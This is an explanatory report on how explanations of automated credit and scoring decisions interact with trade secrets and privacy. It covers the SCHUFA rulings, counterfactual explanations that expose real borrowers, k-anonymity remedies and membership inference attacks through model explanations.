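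The Vienna court had also asked which rights an applicant must have if others examine the evidence in her absence. The CJEU considered this question together with several others and did not list any such rights. It therefore remains uncertain whether she may propose tests, appoint an expert who is allowed to see the data, or read a summary of what the authority found. An applicant who can ask the authority to compare refusals for part-time workers has a real chance of finding indirect discrimination, whereas one who can only wait for a letter saying that everything is in order has to trust the authority instead of the company.

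The people whose data might be disclosed have even less say. They probably do not know about the case, and the judgment does not require anyone to hear them. Their protection depends on the authority or court considering their interests without being asked.

The CJEU also did not specify whether a controller such as a bank must send disputed material to the authority as soon as a customer asks for an explanation, or only once she has complained or sued. Either way, the duty applies where the controller "takes the view" that the information contains protected data. A bank that leaves something out without saying so, and sends the applicant a plausible letter about her balance, may never trigger the procedure.

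### Trade secrets and other people's privacy

The CJEU applies the same procedure to trade secrets and third-party data, but they are different interests. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if people in the relevant line of business do not generally know it or have ready access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit score can easily meet this definition. But a weight derived from the records of millions of people will normally reveal almost nothing about any one of them, so a company that refuses to disclose it does so for competitive reasons.

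A company can choose to give up its own trade secret, but it cannot waive a former borrower's privacy on his behalf, even if his repayment history has commercial value to the company. The two also need different protection. Removing names helps protect the borrower but not a secret formula. A court order that forbids the applicant's lawyer to pass on what she reads may protect a formula almost completely, but it still lets a stranger learn about the borrower's debts.

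The directive's rules for keeping secrets confidential in court give the opposing party more access than the Vienna court's black box. A judge may limit access to documents and hearings, but the group with access must include at least one person from each side, along with the lawyers. These rules cover lawsuits about the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a secret, so they do not apply directly to someone who has asked for an explanation. The CJEU set no similar minimum for the woman refused a phone contract, so she has no guarantee of seeing the evidence, unlike someone accused of stealing a trade secret.

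Companies have an obvious motive to blur the distinction between protecting their other customers and protecting their formula, because the first sounds like a better reason for secrecy. An official who can examine the disputed material can tell which reason applies, and this may be the procedure's greatest practical merit.

### Four judgments on SCHUFA

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, applied the same article to SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA reports that it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Lenders, phone companies and others buy its scores before deciding whether to sign a contract.

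In *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, Rijo (2026) uses the written judgments to describe SCHUFA's scoring method. SCHUFA compares the data it holds on a person with statistical groups of people who had similar profiles in the past, and calculates the probability that the person will pay. It sorts the data into types, starting with general data, which include date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used. The other types are past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the amount of credit in use, the length of the credit history and, in some circumstances, address data. The parties disagreed about how much each type contributes to the scores.

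The four claimants had asked SCHUFA about their scores and received letters in 2023. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these letters, which contained a table of every score that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months. For each score, the letter gave a rating level, a probability of payment and risk ratings for the data types. It also gave a "base score" of 20.22%. The probabilities that SCHUFA had sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, more than a tenfold difference, and the letter did not explain why.

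A regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this man's request for an explanation. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is. It did not require SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed this case and the three parallel ones to the Bundesgerichtshof, which set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back for a new hearing.

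SCHUFA won mainly because of a condition that the Dresden court had skipped. The right to have a score explained depends on an automated decision under Article 22. Pfitzer sets out three requirements for this: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that SCHUFA makes an automated decision whenever it calculates a score. But a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies on it decisively when entering into, performing or ending a contract. This requirement goes back to an earlier CJEU judgment on SCHUFA, Case C‑634/21 of December 2023, which treated the calculation of a score as an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the man.

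The Bundesgerichtshof also found the orders too vague. They left unclear which criteria influence a score "most strongly" and what SCHUFA would have to write about *Aussagekraft*, so the claimants have to reword their requests.

The court's reasons do, however, favour the claimants on what an explanation must contain. If a score did decide a contract, the 2023 letter was inadequate. SCHUFA must do more than list types of data with ratings between "++" and "–". It must explain its criteria for those ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other, and it must address obvious puzzles such as the widely differing scores for one bank. Following the CJEU, the court did not require a complex formula or an account of every step in the calculation.

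SCHUFA had objected in general terms that such explanations would reveal a business secret. The objection failed because trade secrets are not absolutely protected. When a company invokes one, a court or supervisory authority has to weigh the company's interests against the claimant's. Explaining how much payment defaults count compared with the length of a credit history also reveals much less than publishing the formula would. SCHUFA could still try to show that a particular detail is secret and that its interest in that detail outweighs the claimant's.

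Two news reports accurately described different parts of this mixed result. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) led with the court overturning the earlier judgments, and Rijo led with SCHUFA losing its general secrecy defence.

The Dresden court must now establish, for each score, whether a company relied on what SCHUFA sent it. It must also establish whether SCHUFA passes on the base score. SCHUFA maintains that it never does, and that it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned. If that is true, the base score does not significantly affect anyone, and the claimants have no right to an explanation of it, even though it is the only score SCHUFA produces specifically for them.

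SCHUFA's system depends on data about tens of millions of people and derives each score from how others with similar profiles behaved, but other people's privacy played no visible part in these cases. The claimants asked for criteria and weights, which are facts about SCHUFA's method, and the dispute was about commercial secrecy. It therefore lends little support to the view that explanation and privacy exclude each other.

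The claimants' most notable loss concerned the scope of the right of access, not secrecy or privacy. According to Pfitzer, the Bundesgerichtshof held that this right does not cover information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model, so the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a score's *Aussagekraft* (informative value). SCHUFA could provide some of this information without exposing anyone. In a hypothetical example, it might report that of 10,000 people with a predicted 20% probability of paying, 2,300 paid. A person who wants to argue that the model is wrong about people like her would find that figure more useful than the model's weights. Under the court's reading of Article 15, she cannot demand it, even if a privacy technique would make it safe to release.

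### Proving that the score did the damage

A claimant who must show that a score decided her application is at a disadvantage, because the bank knows how it decided and she does not. The bank can point to a bad score from SCHUFA, while SCHUFA can say that the bank made the decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, compares this to a game of ping-pong with the customer as the ball.

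The Bundesgerichtshof made it much easier to prove that a decision was due mainly to a SCHUFA score. The claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that, at about the same time, this company or an affiliated one made a decision against her about a contract. A court will then presume that the decision was due mainly to the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score on Monday and the bank turns the customer down on Tuesday, she doesn't have to produce the bank's internal memos.

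Six higher regional courts had required more, and the Bundesgerichtshof expressly disagreed with them. It also rejected an argument based on banks' duty under German banking law to assess creditworthiness themselves, reasoning that this duty does not show how much weight a score actually carries. It based the presumption on the principle of effectiveness, under which national courts must make sure that people can use their EU rights in practice.

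Three weeks before the judgments, in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026), the legal scholar Ruth Janal accused German civil courts of neglecting this principle. She argued that most of them had carried on as usual after three CJEU rulings on credit bureaus in 2023 and 2025, and had found new arguments for their old positions. The presumption partly addresses her criticism, at least on proof.

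It does not answer Hubrig's objection that the explanation comes too late. A person who wants to know how SCHUFA rates her before she looks for a flat has no right to learn how it weighs her data until somebody has refused her. Hubrig thinks the court has turned a way for people to control their own data into a way to limit damage afterwards.

The text of the GDPR gives her some support. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic involved where there is an automated decision under Article 22 and "at least in those cases", a phrase that sets a minimum and does not obviously exclude other cases. The CJEU also reads Article 15 together with Articles 13 and 14, whose duties normally arise before any decision. But Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects, and an unused score has had none. The Bundesgerichtshof's reading is defensible, but it leaves people unable to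 spot a mistake in the weighting of their data until it has harmed them. They can still see the stored data and have errors in it corrected without waiting for a refusal.

### Whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision

The CJEU said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. How well it does this depends on what they want to contest. If SCHUFA has recorded a default that never happened, a list of data and weights will show the claimant what to correct and how much it matters. SCHUFA's explanation of the difference between the scores of 2.13% and 22.43% might also reveal an error.

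A complaint about the model itself is much harder to pursue. The claimant may suspect that SCHUFA weighs addresses too heavily or treats women unfairly. She can learn from the weights what SCHUFA does, but they give her little evidence that it is wrong. For that she would need to know how well the scores predict payment or how other people fared. The Bundesgerichtshof has placed the first outside the right of access, and the second is third-party data, which would go to the authority or court first. And if Douglas is right that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a complex model, a claimant may dispute a reason that was not the real one.

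Confidential balancing could make up for some of this, if authorities have the staff and the will to test models themselves. But the CJEU wants case-by-case decisions. If one in 10,000 of the people in SCHUFA's files disputed an explanation in a given year, there would be 6,800 disputes, each needing someone who understands both statistics and law. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to determine what information CK was entitled to.

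Much of that work would be repetitive. The reasoning in the four SCHUFA judgments is almost word for word the same, as Rijo notes, because the claimants all wanted to know about one scoring system. Each case raises the questions of whether the system's weights are a trade secret and how much of them SCHUFA can reveal without serious commercial harm, and the answers will hardly vary between claimants. A regulator could examine the system once and let everyone use the findings. This would work less well for third-party privacy, because a table of borrowers that is safe to show a stranger may not be safe to show a neighbour who could recognise someone in it.

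Legislatures can also reduce the number of disputes by deciding which scores may exist. Janal mentions that private credit bureaus in France may not collect data about consumers, so a French applicant has no bureau score that needs explaining. Germany regulates scoring instead. Section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026, and six days later the country's data protection authorities set out their reading of it in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). The section permits some score-based automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR would otherwise prohibit, but companies still need a legal basis under Article 6 to process personal data. The authorities also want companies to take into account the value judgements behind the section's lists of criteria, even when a score does not lead to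 an automated decision.

This approach has a drawback for people who want to contest a score. Article 22(3) grants the right to contest a decision only under the contract and consent exceptions. Where national law authorises the decision, as section 37a does, Article 22 requires that law to provide suitable safeguards but does not list them. German applicants' ability to contest a score will therefore depend partly on what the legislature wrote and how courts apply it.

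Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been switching to a new score that uses twelve criteria and that it advertises as more transparent. A score with so few inputs is much easier to explain, and explaining it should not require anybody else's data. Consumers still complained to vzbv about its transparency. Even a complete explanation from SCHUFA would only partly help a rejected customer, because the bureau cannot grant her the loan. She has to take the explanation back to the bank, which may say it has its own reasons, and then she has to ask for those too.

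## A refused loan explained by comparison with another applicant

A bank that has to explain a refusal can compare the applicant with someone it would have accepted. Some software searches the training data for the most similar person with a better result and lists the differences. This list, a counterfactual explanation, also describes a real borrower.

### A letter that describes Anna

This example is invented. The loan applicant from the first section is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. Suppose she also owes $2,000 and lives in postcode 2017. The bank built its model from the records of eight past borrowers. The last column shows what the model would decide if they applied today.

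| Name (deleted from the file) | Age | Sex | Postcode | Income | Balance | Debts | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 34 | F | 2018 | $60,000 | $9,000 | $2,000 | Accept |
| Beth | 37 | F | 2018 | $80,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | Accept |
| Carla | 39 | F | 2018 | $72,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | Accept |
| Dora | 31 | F | 2017 | $48,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 | Refuse |
| Emil | 35 | M | 2017 | $52,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | Refuse |
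| Frank | 36 | M | 2031 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Accept |
| Georg | 38 | M | 2017 | $55,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | Refuse |
| Hanna | 52 | F | 2031 | $85,000 | $15,000 | $0 | Accept |

The model adds income and balance and subtracts debts, all in thousands of dollars. It accepts anyone whose total is at least 30 plus their age, and it ignores sex and postcode. The applicant needs 62 but has 50 + 4 − 2 = 52, so the bank refuses her.

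Anna is the most similar to the applicant among the five people the model accepts. The bank therefore writes that the applicant would have got the loan if she had been two years older, lived in postcode 2018, earned $10,000 more and had $5,000 more in her account. The letter does not name Anna, but the applicant can add the differences to her own details to get a woman of 34 in postcode 2018 who earns $60,000 and has $9,000 in the bank. She can also tell that this woman owes $2,000, the same as she does, because the bank listed every difference and did not list debt. If the applicant knows Anna and knows that Anna once borrowed from this bank, she has learned Anna's income, bank balance and debt.

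The letter is also poor advice. Moving to postcode 2018 would not improve her chances, and being older would make it harder to get the loan.

### The explanation linkage attack

*The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an explanation linkage attack. The attacker combines an explanation with background information to identify the person it is based on. Goethals's doctoral thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (2024), gives a fuller account. It divides personal data into identifiers, such as names, which the bank removes; private attributes, such as income; and quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and postcode. Other people can easily find out Anna's quasi-identifiers, and although none of them identifies her alone, the combination may.

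Goethals cites an estimate that ZIP code, sex and date of birth are enough to re-identify 87% of Americans. The bank's letter gives Anna's age in years, which is far less precise than a date of birth. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the training data, which is a strong assumption for a bank because its customer list is not public. A stranger who finds fifty 34-year-old women in postcode 2018 cannot tell which of them borrowed, so the danger comes mainly from people who already know Anna, such as a colleague or former husband who knows about her loan.

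Whether the attack is possible depends on the software. NICE, a method for producing counterfactuals, finds the nearest training record that gets a different decision and, in its standard version, returns it unchanged. According to Goethals, Google's What-If Tool and the FACE method also return real records. This is quick, and it ensures that the combination of details is possible, whereas an algorithm that makes up its own combinations may produce a 25-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

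NICE also has settings that copy the neighbour's values into the applicant's record one at a time until the decision changes. In the invented example, Anna's income alone would be enough, because 60 + 4 − 2 = 62. The bank would then advise the applicant to earn $60,000, without disclosing Anna's age or postcode. Goethals warns that these settings can still return a real record or one very close to it. Even so, an engineer who changes one setting may spare Anna most of the exposure, though neither she nor the applicant is likely to hear of the change.

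### Making the comparison fit three people

As a remedy, Goethals and her co-authors proposed making each explanation *k*-anonymous, which means that its quasi-identifiers must fit at least *k* people in the training data. Their algorithm, CF-K, starts from the real record. If fewer than *k* people share its quasi-identifiers, CF-K randomly picks one of the closest records with the desired decision and widens the description to cover both people. It repeats this until the description fits at least *k* people, then tries small changes that might improve the result.

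With *k* = 3, the bank has to describe Anna in a way that also fits two other borrowers. The smallest change that does this is widening her age to 34–39, because Beth and Carla are also women in postcode 2018. The bank then tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been two to seven years older, lived in postcode 2018, earned $60,000 and had $9,000 in her account.

Goethals measures the downside of this in two ways. *Information loss* is the average widening across the quasi-identifiers. For a number such as age, the loss is the width of the new range divided by the width of the range in the whole dataset. For a category such as postcode, the loss is zero if the description covers only one value, and otherwise the share of all existing values it covers. The ages in the table run from 31 to 52, so the loss for age is 5/21, or 24%. Sex and postcode have not changed, so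 the average over the three is 8%.

*Pureness* measures whether the advice still works:

pureness = combinations that get the desired decision / all combinations that fit the description.

The range from 34 to 39 covers six ages. Someone with Anna's finances has a total of 67, which is enough up to age 37 but not at 38 or 39, so the pureness is 4/6, or 67%. If the applicant took six years to reach Anna's income and balance, the bank would refuse her again, even though it had told her in its letter that 38 was within the range. Beth and Carla do not have this problem because they earn more.

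Anna's protection is also incomplete. CF-K widens only the quasi-identifiers and leaves her exact income, balance and debts in the explanation. A neighbour who knows that Beth and Carla earn well over $60,000 can rule them out. Several letters together can also reveal more than any one of them. Suppose another refused customer receives a comparison with the same three amounts, but for a woman aged 31–37 in postcode 2017 or 2018. That description fits Dora, Anna and Beth. Anyone who sees both letters and guesses that they come from the same record can narrow it to Anna or Beth.

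The bank could also widen the amounts into ranges, and write that the applicant needs an income of $60,000–80,000, a balance of $6,000–9,000 and debts of $2,000–5,000. But with the lowest income and balance and the highest debts in those ranges, her total would be 60 + 6 − 5 = 61, which is too low even at her present age.

Goethals acknowledges that background knowledge and combined explanations can defeat *k*-anonymity. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (2025) reports that non-experts often dismiss such attacks because the attacker needs information from elsewhere. That objection is weak when the likely attacker is a neighbour, who may already have the information.

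### What the remedy cost in experiments

Goethals tested CF-K on six datasets. For each, she trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 60% of the records. She explained up to 1,000 unfavourable decisions about the remaining records, with *k* set to 10. For comparison, she made the data *k*-anonymous with Mondrian, an established algorithm, and took explanations from the anonymised data.

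| Dataset (what the model predicts) | People | Unique by quasi-identifiers | Information loss, CF-K | Pureness, CF-K | Information loss, Mondrian | Pureness, Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 16.0% | 90.3% |
| CMC (contraceptive method) | 1,473 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 7.1% | 69.2% |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 83.7% | 21.4% | 98.5% | 59.6% | 90.5% |
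| Heart (heart disease) | 303 | 4.6% | 2.8% | 100% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Hospital (costs) | 8,160 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 91.4% | 26.0% | 63.8% |
| Informs (income) | 5,000 | 76.2% | 10.0% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 72.4% |

The German dataset is the closest to the loan example. An information loss of 21.4% would turn an exact age into a band of about eleven years if ages ran from 20 to 70. Yet the advice almost always worked in this dataset, so the applicant lost precision but could still rely on what the bank told her. Goethals suggests that vagueness can even be useful. If being a teacher or a nurse would do equally well, an applicant learns more from seeing both options than from seeing only one.

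The figure of 83.7% probably overstates how easily a stranger could identify a borrower. Goethals treated eight attributes in the German dataset as quasi-identifiers, including job, housing and time at the current address. Most people in a group of 1,000 will have a unique combination of these attributes, but in a large city many of them would share theirs with someone else.

CF-K lost less information than Mondrian in every dataset, because it only has to widen the records the bank uses in explanations. Its explanations also stayed fairly realistic. In the German data, their average distance from the nearest training record was 1.22, compared with 2.48 to 2.94 for the settings of NICE that alter the record.

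In five of the six datasets, explanations for the minority group lost more information than those for the majority. A person with few similar people in the data needs a broader description to stay anonymous. Pureness did not differ between the groups.

The pureness figures are high partly because CF-K takes pureness into account when it searches for a solution. The figures also all come from random forests, so a bank that uses another kind of model would have to measure any loss of pureness on that model.

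### Later methods

One alternative is to compare the applicant with a typical borrower instead of a real one. *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes a method that groups similar records and uses the centre of each group, with enough noise added to satisfy differential privacy. The centre of Anna, Beth and Carla would be a woman of about 37 who earns roughly $71,000. Even before noise is added, the applicant would then aim for an income $11,000 higher than she needs. The noise for a group of three would also have to be very large. Groups of several thousand borrowers would need much less noise relative to their size, but their centres might still be far from the applicant.

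Other methods protect the applicant instead. Nomeir, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Private Counterfactual Retrieval*, adapt a technique for fetching an entry from a database without its operator learning which one. The applicant gets the exact nearest accepted record, and the bank learns nothing about her. This could help someone who wants to know her chances before she applies. It does little for Anna, and the bank could not tell that it had disclosed her record. Nomeir and colleagues state that some leakage from the database is inevitable, and they propose ways to reduce it. *What If, But Privately* (2025) continues this work.

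In *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI*, Berning, Dunning and colleagues (2026) deal with data that several organisations hold about the same people. A bank might know Anna's income, for instance, and a credit bureau her debts. Their algorithm finds the nearest record with a different label while the data remain encrypted, so the organisations do not have to show each other their files. It works for thousands of records with no loss of accuracy. Encryption protects Anna during the search, but if the applicant then receives the record that the search found, she can identify Anna just as before. To prevent that, the bank still has to make the answer vaguer, which lowers its quality. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) cite 2024 work by Berning and others as evidence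 of this loss of quality.

Allana and colleagues themselves studied feature attribution, which doesn't compare the applicant with another person. It has its own privacy risk, because an attacker who sees how much each input contributed to a decision can try to infer sensitive facts about the person who received it. The researchers tested synthetic training data, differentially private training and added noise as defences. In the best case, these reduced the risk by 49.47% while preserving the quality of the explanations. The person at risk is the applicant, so the danger depends largely on whether anyone else sees her letter.

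### What an American lender has to write

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The regulation's sample notice, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile in August 2026, has a section for "Principal Reason(s)". These rules do not require lenders to compare the applicant with another borrower.

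The lender may still use other borrowers' data to choose the reasons. One method the official interpretation accepts is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for people who only just passed. In the invented table, Anna and Carla passed by the smallest margins. Their average income is $66,000 and their average balance is $8,500, so the applicant is $16,000 short on income and $4,500 short on balance. Her notice would list income first and account balance second. It would not include the averages, and she could not trace the two reasons back to Anna or Carla.

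She also could not work out from the notice that another $10,000 in her account would have been enough to get the loan. The notice would help her spot some mistakes, though. If the lender gave "debts" as the main reason, she would suspect an error in her file, since she owes only $2,000.

There is now less official guidance on how these duties apply to machine learning. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms, and its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick a reason on the sample form unless it was the real one. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its online list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message as Circular 2022-03, but this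 may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn circular. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and principal reasons.

### Whether another form of explanation removes the conflict

If an applicant wants to know how to get a loan, the bank can avoid the conflict over Anna's record. It can calculate from the applicant's own data that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough, which is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian case. This is more useful than the American notice and more direct than the comparison with Anna. The $14,000 figure will go out of date, because the model will require $16,000 by the time the applicant is 34, but the bank can also state how the target changes with age, which requires nothing from Anna's file.

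Because this alternative exists, a European bank would find it hard to show that sending out Anna's details is necessary, as Article 5 of the GDPR requires.

Some risk remains even if the bank never copies a record, because it trained the model on Anna's data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who has only a collection of released counterfactuals, and no access to the model, can successfully infer whether a person's data was used to train it. A bank therefore cannot rely on limiting how many questions each customer may ask, because customers can pool their letters.

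Postcode plays no part in the model's decisions, but the refused applicant might reasonably suspect that the bank is penalising her neighbourhood. In the table, the model refuses all three borrowers from postcode 2017, where she lives, and accepts all five from elsewhere. The comparison with Anna would strengthen her suspicion because it lists postcode among the differences. The American notice would not mention postcode, so she would have to take the lender's word that it played no part. An expert with access to the model could settle this by changing 2017 to 2018 in her file and seeing that her total is still 52. The expert would need the other borrowers' records to find out why people in her neighbourhood so rarely have the income and savings the model requires, or whether those requirements predict repayment equally well there.

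## Experiments on whether explanations reveal who was in the training data

Membership inference, or working out whose records were in the training data, is more harmful in some settings than others. If Anna's bank lends to all sorts of people, a successful attack would reveal only that she once borrowed there. In medicine, it can reveal a diagnosis. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the best treatment for one disease. If its developers used only records of patients with that disease, identifying someone in the training data reveals that they have it.

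Being in the training data reveals less about a person's health when the model detects a disease, because its developers also need records of healthy people. If half the training records came from patients, a person in the data would have a 50% chance of having the disease, which for most diseases is still far above the rate in the general population.

In most of the experiments below, the attacker already holds the person's record and wants to know only whether the developers used it.

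### Why an explanation can carry a trace of membership

Training reduces a model's errors on the training records, so the model usually does better on those records than on new ones. When the difference is large, the model is overfitted. An attacker who knows the right answer for a person can measure the model's error, or loss, on that person's record and guess that the record is a "member" of the training data if the loss is low.

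An explanation can give a similar hint. The simplest feature attribution for a neural network is the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes as each input changes. Training tends to push the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches, away from the training records. Far from the boundary the score is nearly flat, so attributions for training records tend to be small.

A model with a single layer shows the effect. Its score is *f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))*, and the gradient for input *i* is

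*∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ f(x) (1 − f(x))*.

Suppose the score is 0.98 for a patient in the training data and 0.60 for a similar patient who is not. The factor *f(1 − f)* is 0.0196 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so every attribution is about twelve times larger for the second patient. But anyone who has seen the two scores can calculate this factor without an explanation. In a network with many layers, the score and gradient are less closely related, and the explanation may contain information that the score does not.

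*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, describes two further ways to infer membership from an explanation. The explanation may reveal how far a record is from the decision boundary, as a counterfactual does. It may also show the attacker which inputs to alter when testing how stable the model's answer is. Liu, Wu and colleagues built an attack of the second kind in *Please Tell Me More*. They changed the inputs that the explanation marked as important and found that the model's confidence fell more for members than for non-members.

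### The founding study

Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick first posted *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* in 2019. They trained neural networks on six datasets and gave the attacker equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time. The attacker submitted each record, received the model's explanation and guessed that the record was in the training data if the attributions varied across its features by less than a chosen cut-off. An attacker can choose the cut-off by training a "shadow" model on similar data and seeing which value works for that model. With three shadow models, the attack did almost as well as with the best possible cut-off.

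| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient attack beat a coin flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping habits) | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (readmission of diabetics) | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (income) | 85% | 85% | No |

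On the Adult and Hospital datasets, no attack worked, not even one that used the loss. Those models did about as well on new records as on training records, so the attacks had little difference to detect. The models trained on photographs were badly overfitted, but their gradients varied so much from picture to picture that the spread of the gradients was a poor guide to membership.

The number of inputs also matters. Shokri, Strobel and Zick generated artificial datasets and found almost no link between gradients and membership with up to about 100 inputs. A link appeared at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 inputs and weakened beyond that as the models failed to learn. When the number of records is fixed, adding inputs makes the records sparser, so the model can more easily fit each one individually. The Purchase dataset has 600 inputs, Texas has 6,170 and Hospital has 127.

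Two methods that work by perturbation, meaning that they alter the input many times and observe the results, did not leak at all in these tests. They were LIME, which uses random records near the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. The evidence for LIME is limited because the method is slow, so the researchers tested it only on Purchase and Texas, with models trained on 1,000 records each. In that smaller setting the gradient attack also failed on Purchase, so only the Texas result shows a difference between LIME and gradients.

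Shokri, Strobel and Zick conjectured that perturbation methods are safe because they query the model with artificial records unlike anything in the training data. They saw this as a drawback, because if a model has in effect memorised the answer for a patient, a faithful explanation ought to reflect that. A method that misses the memorisation protects the patient by describing the model less accurately.

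In these experiments, an attacker who combined the prediction, the explanation and the loss did no better than one who used the best single source. The experiments found no evidence that an explanation revealed anything more once the attacker had the loss.

### Unequal exposure of minorities

Example-based explanations leaked far more. The method in the study measures the influence of each training record by retraining the model without it and seeing how much the loss on the case in question changes. The explanation then shows the most influential records. A record often strongly influences its own prediction, so an attacker who submits Anna's record may get it back in the explanation. If that happens, the attacker knows that the bank holds her record and doesn't have to infer it statistically.

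When each explanation showed five records, 63% of the training records in Hospital appeared in their own explanations, and 21% of those in Adult. Some groups were much more exposed than others:

| Dataset and group | Share of dataset | Records that appear in their own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, everyone | 100% | 63% |
| Children under 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| African American | 19% | 66% |
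| Caucasian | 75% | 62% |
| Adult, everyone | 100% | 21% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| White | 86% | 21% |
| Black | 10% | 16% |
| Aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

The figure for children is based on only about four children in each training set of 2,000, although the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. The differences between ethnic groups in Hospital are small. In Adult, Black people and teenagers were less exposed than average. Shokri, Strobel and Zick say this is because these groups were easy to predict: hardly anyone under 20 in the data earned more than $50,000, so no single teenager's record made much difference to the model.

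Explanations therefore seem to expose people who are unusual in a way that matters to the prediction. Members of small groups are often unusual in this sense, but not always. The authors still called the pattern troubling, since explanations are partly meant to protect minorities from biased systems. They suspected that minorities must either have their data revealed or receive poorer explanations. The previous section's experiments with *k*-anonymous counterfactuals fit the second possibility, because explanations for minorities usually had to be vaguer.

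An attacker who chooses queries carefully can also collect records without knowing them in advance. One algorithm recovered 1,790 of 1,800 images of dogs and fish. On Adult and Hospital, which have far fewer inputs, it recovered less than 5% of the records, though a second method that resubmitted each recovered record recovered more.

### Counting the people an attacker can identify

Average accuracy is a poor measure of harm because an attacker who is right 60% of the time may do only slightly better than chance on each person and identify nobody with confidence. Newer studies therefore fix the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, often at 0.1%, and measure the share of members it correctly identifies. At that setting, random guessing would identify 0.1% of members.

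*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reran the founding study's type of attack on CIFAR-10 with seven explanation methods. The attack was right 59% to 62% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training-set members.

Huang and colleagues designed a stronger attack for this purpose. They took image models that others had already trained on general pictures and trained them further on five specific datasets. For each dataset they trained 33 models, each on a random half of 20,000 images, and attacked every model in turn with the help of the other 32. For any one image, about half the helper models had used it in training. The attacker adds up the absolute values of the attributions for the image and compares the total with the totals from the two groups of helpers:

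*Λ = p(total | trained with the image) / p(total | trained without it)*.

A high ratio suggests that the image was in the training data. The next table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Accuracy on new images | Members found with gradients | Members found with approximate SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 101 (dishes) | 84% | 21.0% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 96% | 9.3% | 0.6% |
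| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 80% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

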